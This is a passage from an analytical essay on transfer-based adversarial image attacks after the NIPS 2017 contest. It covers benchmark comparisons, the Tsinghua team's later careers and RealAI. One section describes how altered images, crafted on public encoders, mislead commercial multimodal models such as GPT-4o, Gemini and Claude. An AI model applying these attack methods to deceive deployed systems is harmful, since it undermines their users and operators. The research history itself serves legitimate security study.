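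Shared targets should make results comparable, but the baseline often differed from the entry it was supposed to represent. Lin and colleagues describe the momentum attack as the contest's winning solution, but they ran it on four ordinary networks, while TSAIL's entry had eight surrogates, half of them adversarially trained. Their version fooled Xie's defence on 29.3% of images at a budget of 16. The real entry had managed 43.2% in the contest, where the average budget was only about 10. (On the denoiser the difference went the other way, 36.9% against 13.6%, probably because of the larger budget.)

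The baseline success rate of the momentum attack varied from paper to paper, even with the same surrogate, target, perturbation budget and number of steps. Momentum examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of images in the original tests, 43.6% in those of Wang and He and 44.5% in those of Wang, Lin and colleagues. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) got 54.3% in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*. They reported 60.7% for their own attack, which replaces momentum with Adam, an optimiser that also tracks the squares of past gradients. This gain is smaller than the spread between the four baselines. Comparisons within one paper can still be sound, but a higher figure in a different paper may be due to different test images rather than a better attack.

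Long lists of defences were also less varied than they seemed. Wang and He report that their strongest combination had an average success rate of 90.1% against "nine advanced defense methods". Five of the nine are filters or purifiers placed in front of the same ensemble-trained Inception v3, so an attack that transfers well to that network has an advantage against all five.

The habit mainly hid how weak a test the old defences had become. By 2019 researchers knew that the denoiser offered no white-box protection, so it could be useful only against transferred images. The strongest attack of Lin and colleagues fooled it on 96.1% of images, using only ordinary networks as surrogates. In the 2026 benchmark, with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the best attack that changes the input or the gradient fooled the denoiser on 98.1% of images, up from 17.9% for plain momentum. On an adversarially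 trained network, the error rate rose only from 40.6% to 60.9%. Plain I-FGSM, which hardly transfers, also left that network with 39.7% errors, so most of the 40.6% is probably photographs it gets wrong without any attack. Success against the denoiser is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work against a robust classifier.

Most later papers also make transfer attacks look weaker than they are by computing their examples only on ordinary networks, although TSAIL had included adversarially trained ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) treats attack and defence as a game in which the attacker chooses both an attack and a surrogate. When the attacker could also choose a defended surrogate, the expected loss of accuracy was 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 (a difference of 12.58 percentage points) and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet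 (4.22 points).

### Re-evaluations under equal settings

Wang, Ge and colleagues designed their benchmark to deal with inconsistent baselines. They sorted the attacks into six classes and compared them within each class. For most classes, they used one ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested transfer to three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. Nearly all the attacks that transform the image, change the loss, modify the surrogate or combine several models run on top of MI-FGSM and so use momentum, except for methods that replace the optimiser.

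The table covers the momentum family. The last column again leaves out the surrogate, and the costs follow from the methods' original settings.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Guided denoiser | Average of twelve unseen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1 | 17.9% | 33.1% |
| With Nesterov lookahead | 1 | 18.2% | 35.0% |
| With translation invariance | 1 | 25.4% | 33.9% |
| With input diversity | 1 | 42.0% | 45.6% |
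| With scale invariance | 5 | 35.6% | 43.5% |
| With variance tuning | 21 | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| With enhanced momentum | 11 | 42.5% | 50.9% |

By the published averages, plain momentum is joint 21st of the 27 attacks in the gradient class. The five below it are FGSM, I-FGSM and three later methods. Two of those three extend I-FGSM without momentum, so their rank is weak evidence about the ideas behind them. The third, an attack based on Adam, does use momentum, yet it does worse than plain momentum on all twelve unseen targets. It is not the version by Yin and colleagues, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a better optimiser for training networks is automatically better for transfer.

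Many claimed gains disappear against a stronger baseline. Ten of the 21 gradient attacks listed after variance tuning have a lower average than it does. The same happens in other classes of attack. One attack trains a separate network to find the most harmful image transformations and averages 35% on unseen targets, while simple random resizing and padding averages 46%. Another adds an alignment network to the surrogate and only matches plain momentum.

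The benchmark's ensemble results contradict its conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that adaptive methods outperform it. On the nine targets that were not surrogates, simple averaging reaches 52.2%, while the four methods Wang, Ge and colleagues cite for this claim reach 52.6%, 51.7%, 51.4% and 43.2%. The last figure is for the common weakness attack, another Tsinghua method. The best method by a clear margin, at 63.0%, draws many varied surrogates from a statistical model of the network's parameters.

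On average, translation invariance does about as well as plain momentum, but it does worse on three of the four vision transformers, nearly ties on the fourth, and does much better against some defences. Against DiffPure, the purifier based on a diffusion model, it raises the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3%. A perturbation designed for defended targets is therefore not necessarily a good choice for undefended ones.

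The attacks use the same perturbation budget and number of steps but different amounts of computation. Over ten steps, variance tuning needs 210 gradients, while input diversity needs ten. This difference would have mattered a lot in the contest, because TSAIL's ten ordinary steps on eight networks already took most of the time allowed. Input diversity gives by far the largest improvement per gradient of any change in the table. The benchmark also tests only one perturbation budget, so its ranking may not hold at others.

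Momentum may also add little to attacks that are already strong. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that adding it to the best combinations leaves their average success about the same or slightly lower. This fits the small drop in success when momentum was added to input diversity against the denoiser. An attack that already averages over many transformed images or nearby points has less erratic movement for momentum to smooth.

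As in the contest, the choice of surrogate matters more than the rule for taking steps, and the largest improvements come from attacks that change the surrogate. The best input-based attack in the 2026 benchmark randomly perturbs the surrogate as well as transforming the image, and fools the unseen targets 90.4% of the time. Another method retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely. It fools the targets 85.8% of the time on average and causes a 70.8% error rate on the adversarially trained network, more than any other attack on ResNet-50.

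Targeted attacks have improved even more. In 2017, the Tsinghua team's targeted examples almost never transferred to ensemble-trained networks, even at a budget of 48. In the 2026 benchmark, an attack that learns which transformations to apply ran for 300 steps on one ResNet-50 at a budget of 16. It made Inception v3 give the chosen label on 79.4% of images and the guided denoiser on 86.8%, but the adversarially trained network on only 0.2%.

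### Multimodal models

A multimodal model accepts pictures as well as text. Many such systems pass a picture through an image encoder, a network that converts it into numbers for the language model. Good encoders are publicly available, so an attacker can use them as surrogates for a commercial system.

Yinpeng Dong and Jun Zhu, members of the 2017 team, tested transfer attacks on commercial chatbots with colleagues in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023). They altered photographs from the contest's image set so that public encoders represented them wrongly, then asked the chatbots to describe them. Google's Bard gave a wrong description for 22% of the images, Microsoft's Bing Chat for 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot for 86%. The researchers had no access to the internals of the three systems. Their method included the common weakness attack, which did worse than simple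 averaging in a later benchmark, though that benchmark used different surrogate models.

Two years later, targeted attacks on commercial models succeeded far more often. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. The attack makes a model describe a different picture, chosen in advance. It too relies on several surrogates and varied inputs, comparing random parts of the altered image with the chosen picture.

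In a 2026 follow-up, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues found that the gradients from successive random parts of the image were nearly at right angles, the same instability that momentum was meant to reduce in 2017. They averaged the gradients from several parts at each step and added a form of momentum that reuses gradients from earlier steps. The attack's success rate rose from 98% to 100% on GPT-5, from 83% to 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 8% to 30% on Claude 4.0.

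These rates are not comparable with those for image classifiers, because success here is judged by how closely a written description matches the chosen picture. The gap between 30% and 100% is still informative, since all three models faced the same kind of attack. One possible reason for the gap is that some companies' encoders resemble the public ones more closely than others do. In the contest, too, attacks worked best on defences built from networks that the attacker already had.

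## What the win did for adversarial machine learning in China

Six years after the contest, Dong and Zhu were still publishing transfer attacks, with new co-authors at Tsinghua. The win may have helped their group grow, but the group was already working on adversarial examples when the contest opened in July 2017. The group also had public funding and industrial partners.

### The group before the contest

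In the paper on the momentum attack, Dong and colleagues cite two of the group's own preprints from that summer. Pang, Chao Du and Zhu posted one in June, proposing a way to train classifiers so that a simple test can reject adversarial inputs. Dong, Hang Su, Zhu and Fan Bao posted the other in August, during the contest, and used adversarial examples to make networks easier to interpret. The organisers had announced the contest in May, which may have prompted the August preprint, but Pang's work was almost certainly under way by then.

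In both winning papers, the team thanks the National Natural Science Foundation of China for the same five grants. Judging by the foundation's numbering system, these were awarded between 2013 and 2016. Beijing's own science foundation and a Tsinghua institute for intelligent computing also contributed. The state was therefore funding the laboratory's research before the contest existed, though the grants may have been for other topics.

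The remaining backers were American companies. The attack paper and Liao and colleagues' paper both acknowledge Nvidia's NVAIL programme, which supports university laboratories. Liao and colleagues add that Microsoft Research Asia and the Tsinghua–Intel Joint Research Institute paid for part of the work. Jianguo Li, who co-wrote the attack paper, worked at Intel Labs China. Dong's CV, on a Tsinghua University site, helps explain the connection. Dong was an intern with Li in 2017, and the two published a paper on compressing neural networks that year. Dong was also an intern in the Nvidia programme from 2017 to 2020. The acknowledgements give no sums, so they don't show which backer mattered most.

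Two of the students had already done well in international contests. Dong was on the team that came second in KDD Cup 2016, where entrants predicted the acceptance of research papers. Fangzhou Liao, first author of the denoiser paper, won the 2017 Data Science Bowl with another Tsinghua researcher, Zhe Li (insideHPC, 2017). Entrants had submitted nearly 18,000 algorithms for detecting lung cancer. Liao's experience with medical scans may be one reason the denoiser uses a U-net, a design from medical imaging.

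There was some interest in adversarial machine learning in China outside Tsinghua before the university's team won the contest. A starter guide in Chinese, *Kaggle首席技术官发布——(Kaggle)NIPS 2017对抗学习挑战赛起步指南*, had already appeared on Alibaba Cloud's developer site in 2017. It explains how to produce adversarial images with code by the chief technology officer of Kaggle, the website that hosted the contest, and mentions that Goodfellow had recommended the contest on social media.

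### Careers after 2017

Dong and Pang both finished their bachelor's degrees in 2017, Dong in the month the contest opened, and then began doctorates under Zhu. Judging by their titles, none of Dong's six papers from 2016 and 2017 is about adversarial examples; they cover subjects such as crowds in video and network compression. Five of his six papers from 2018 are about adversarial examples, and at least 15 of the 19 from the next three years concern attacks or defences, including attacks that poison training data.

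Three of the five papers from 2018 came directly out of the contest: the attack paper, the denoiser paper and the organisers' report. A fourth describes that year's follow-up contest, and the fifth, on detecting adversarial examples, continues a subject Pang had worked on before the contest. Taking part clearly did much to set Dong's direction. The effect of winning is harder to separate from that of taking part, since the team could have written up both of its methods after finishing second.

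In September 2017, before the contest result, Tsinghua gave Dong a doctoral fellowship that went to only two students in his department. Some later awards were more closely connected to the contest. In April 2019 VALSE, a Chinese computer-vision community, gave the attack paper a prize for outstanding student work. That December, Dong and Pang received a Tsinghua scholarship for their research on adversarial robustness. Microsoft Research Asia, Baidu and ByteDance awarded Dong fellowships between late 2019 and late 2020.

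Dong became an assistant professor at Tsinghua's College of AI in February 2025. His official profile, Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG*, lists the momentum attack first among his achievements. It gives the paper's citation count, more than 3,600, and lists software from Google, OpenAI and IBM that includes the attack. The profile does not mention the contest, but Dong's own CV lists all three first places.

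The profile also credits the momentum work as the first to break commercial multimodal models, including GPT-4o and Gemini. The group's later attacks deserve more of that credit, because the 2023 experiments on chatbots used newer methods.

Pang finished his doctorate in 2022 and was a senior research scientist at Sea AI Lab in Singapore until Tencent hired him in early 2026. At Tencent he works on Hunyuan, the company's family of large models, and leads reinforcement learning for models that handle images and video as well as text. TMTPost's news report *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan* lists first places at NIPS 2017 and GeekPwn 2018 among his credentials. KrASIA's *Tencent hires Pang Tianyu for Hunyuan*, a short notice relaying Tencent's announcement, mentions his doctorate and previous job but not the contest. A journalist still thought the win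 worth mentioning after eight years, but Tencent could judge Pang by all his later research.

Xiaolin Hu's interests also changed. His earlier publications, listed in Tsinghua University's *Hu, Xiaolin*, include a paper with Ming Liang, another member of the contest team, on recurrent networks that label the parts of a scene. His current page, Tsinghua University's *Xiaolin HU*, lists two main interests, with adversarial attack and defence first and brain-inspired computing second. According to the Chinese version, Tsinghua University's *胡晓林*, he hopes brain-inspired computing will also help fix the weaknesses that adversarial examples expose. The same page lists a first prize he shared at the 2021 Wu Wenjun awards, Chinese awards for AI research, for work on robust and efficient deep learning.

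Hu still works close to the subject of the contest, but now largely on physical objects. His 2025 publications, listed in the bibliography *Xiaolin Hu*, include one on clothing that defeats several defences at once and another on fooling systems that detect people in thermal images.

Hang Su is an author of the attack paper but was not on the contest team, according to the list of members in Kurakin and colleagues' report. He had been publishing with Dong and Zhu since 2016, so the win did not bring him into the group. He is now an associate professor in the same department. His Tsinghua University page, *Hang Su*, lists trustworthy and explainable machine learning first among his research areas. His biography at the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, is also titled *Hang Su* and also lists AI safety.

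### Later contests

Members of the group kept entering contests on attacks and defences. This table lists the results on Dong's CV and one from a later student's page on a Tsinghua University site.

| Date | Contest | Result | Members of the 2017 team |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | GeekPwn CAAD, live round in Las Vegas | 1st | Dong, Pang |
| 2018 | GeekPwn CAAD, three main tracks | 2nd in targeted attack and defence, 3rd in non-targeted attack | Dong, Pang |
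| 2018 | NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, non-targeted attack | 2nd | Dong |
| October 2019 | GeekPwn CAAD, live round and adversarial patches | 1st in both | Dong |
| October 2020 | GeekPwn, deepfakes | 1st | Dong |
| June 2021 | Security AI Challenger, unrestricted attacks on ImageNet | 2nd of 1,599 | None |
| 2022 | International Algorithm Case Competition, robustness | 1st | Dong |

The table may leave out contests that went badly, because researchers choose what to put on their own pages. The changing membership is more informative than the number of wins. From 2019 on, Dong's teammates had not been part of TSAIL in 2017, and the 2021 team included nobody from the original six, so the group had evidently passed on its skills.

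The three main tracks of CAAD 2018 came closest to repeating the 2017 contest, and the Tsinghua team won none of them. Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, had built on TSAIL's published solution. Open code had removed much of the advantage that the 2017 winners might otherwise have kept.

CAAD, the successor to Google Brain's contest, took place less than a year later as part of GeekPwn, a hacking contest that began in China. This was important for the field in China, but Google's format probably had more to do with it than the winners' nationality.

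The group also began to organise contests and workshops. According to his profile, Dong organised the AI Security Challenger Program, a series of contests built on the group's evaluation software, which received coverage in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The group worked with Alibaba on this. Dong also helped to organise six workshops on adversarial machine learning at international conferences between 2021 and 2023.

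The 2021 contest in the table had many more participants than the 2017 contest, whose largest track drew 107 teams. The figure of 1,599 may include people who registered but never submitted a serious entry. Even so, many more people seem to have been willing to try an adversarial attack by then.

### From image classifiers to language models

Dong, Pang, Su and Zhu wrote *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* with three others. The group presented it at CVPR in 2020, and it led to the ARES software. In the contest, a defence's score depended on which attacks other teams entered. A benchmark can correct this weakness by using a fixed set of attacks, so that researchers can test a new model years later and compare it with older ones. Dong, Su and Zhu published an expanded study with other colleagues in 2024.

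The group has since built similar tests for newer systems. At NeurIPS 2024 it presented MultiTrust, which assesses how trustworthy multimodal models are, and T2VSafetyBench, which tests the safety of programs that generate video from text. Dong's papers from 2025 include a benchmark for deceptive behaviour in AI models and a method for finding prompts that get past the safeguards of image generators.

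Defences have changed as well. In 2025 Dong, Zhu and colleagues published a method that trains a language model to reason about the safety of a request before it answers. According to Dong's profile, the method has been "applied to the safety alignment of DeepSeek-R1", a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download and retrain R1, so DeepSeek itself may not have adopted the method.

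The same people are doing this work, with the same general aim of finding a model's failures before an attacker does. But little of it uses the momentum attack or the guided denoiser, and laboratories that never entered the contest also moved from image classifiers to language models. The contest helps explain why these researchers went into AI security, but it explains much less of what they have done since 2023.

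### RealAI

In July 2018, seven months after the team presented its methods at the conference, Tsinghua's AI research institute backed the launch of RealAI, an AI security company. In a recruitment notice, RealAI (2025) describes its main products as a security layer for large models and a system for detecting forged content. It reports several hundred clients in government, finance, education and security, including national ministries and state-owned companies.

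Notrice (2024) reports in *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* that RealAI received public money in April 2024, when the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund took part in a funding round. Two months later the company released RealBelieve, which checks faces in video streams and warns people about AI-generated material while they browse the web. Earlier detectors required users to upload a file, according to Sun (2024) in *China’s RealAI Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*.

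The launch date fits the idea that the win led to the company, but little else supports it. RealAI's introduction for applicants mentions the institute but not the contest. It presents the company's work as part of "third-generation" AI, meaning AI that is secure, trustworthy, reliable and extensible.

RealAI's products also do not resemble the winning entries. The guided denoiser would have been hard to sell by July 2018, because Athalye and Carlini had broken it in April. The group and the company do have contacts, and Pang gave a lecture for RealAI in 2020. The group's expertise may well have helped the company, but it did not depend on winning the contest.

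### Counting papers and citations

The count of 3,600 citations on Dong's profile dates from 2025 or later, which works out at roughly 400 to 500 a year since the first preprint in October 2017. That is a very high rate for a method that adds one line to an existing algorithm. But researchers worldwide cite the paper, so the total measures its influence on the subject, not any change in China.

Worldwide counts of papers have the same limitation. In *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a talk for Alibaba's security team in March 2021, Pang counted titles in Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples. Pang found 961 with "attack" in the title, 332 with "defense" or "defend", and 141 with "adversarial training". These figures do not distinguish between countries or years.

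Testing whether the win affected China as a whole would require comparing Chinese institutions' share of robustness papers with their share of all machine-learning papers, before and after 2017. If both shares rose at the same rate, the general growth of Chinese machine-learning research would be enough to explain the change. If the robustness share rose faster, the win could have caused it, but so could the contest itself or demand from companies that use face recognition.

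Such a count would have to go by institution, not surname. Cihang Xie was at Johns Hopkins University and Sangxia Huang at Sony in Sweden when they came second in 2017, so neither result counts for China. Pang's papers from Sea AI Lab would count at least partly for Singapore.

### How much to credit to the win

The simplest explanation for the group's later success is that it was already strong, with grants, industrial partners, students who did well in contests and a senior researcher, Zhu, who had begun to publish on the subject. Other Chinese researchers were entering the field too. Yucheng Shi and Siyu Wang, a separate team from China, came fourth in both attack tracks of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Tsinghua's result could have inspired them, but a year is a short time to build a competitive team from nothing.

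The win most plausibly helped individual careers. Contest results count with Chinese employers. RealAI's notice, for instance, lists a placing in a technical contest as an advantage for one engineering job. Three first places in a contest run by Google must have been valuable to two students in the first months of their doctorates. But Dong's first fellowship came before the result, and the VALSE prize went to a paper that CVPR had also selected for a spotlight talk, so the win was only one of several advantages.

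The win may also have attracted students to the group. Shuyu Cheng was on one of its contest teams by 2018, and Xiao Yang was on another by 2019. But a large, well-funded laboratory at a leading university attracts students anyway, so their joining doesn't show that the win drew them.

Expertise also spread to other Chinese universities, partly because researchers moved between them. Xingxing Wei was a postdoctoral researcher with Zhu from 2017 to 2019, then moved to Beihang University in Beijing, where he now leads his own laboratory and still publishes with Dong. Wei joined Zhu in the year of the contest, so the result alone can hardly explain his move.

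The momentum attack itself is better evidence, because later methods incorporate it. Lin and colleagues added Nesterov lookahead to it, and Wang and He added variance tuning. Both groups worked mainly at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, so the attack directly influenced work at another Chinese university, and Lin and colleagues described it as the contest's winning solution. However, Xie's group in the United States built on the attack just as readily, so it gave Chinese researchers no particular advantage.

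TSAIL won the non-targeted track by half a percentage point, and a narrow loss would probably have changed little. If Huang had finished ahead, the momentum attack would have transferred just as well, and the team could still have published it two weeks after the deadline.

The later use of the runners-up's methods supports this view. Huang came second in the attack track, nearly matching the winner, and Xie came second in the defence track, but later researchers more often used Xie's simpler method, random resizing and padding. That method and the momentum attack both became standard, although only the momentum attack had come first. Both were short, easy to add to other attacks and available as open code. First place probably brought the momentum attack to people's attention sooner, but researchers in China and elsewhere had good reasons to use it whatever its rank.
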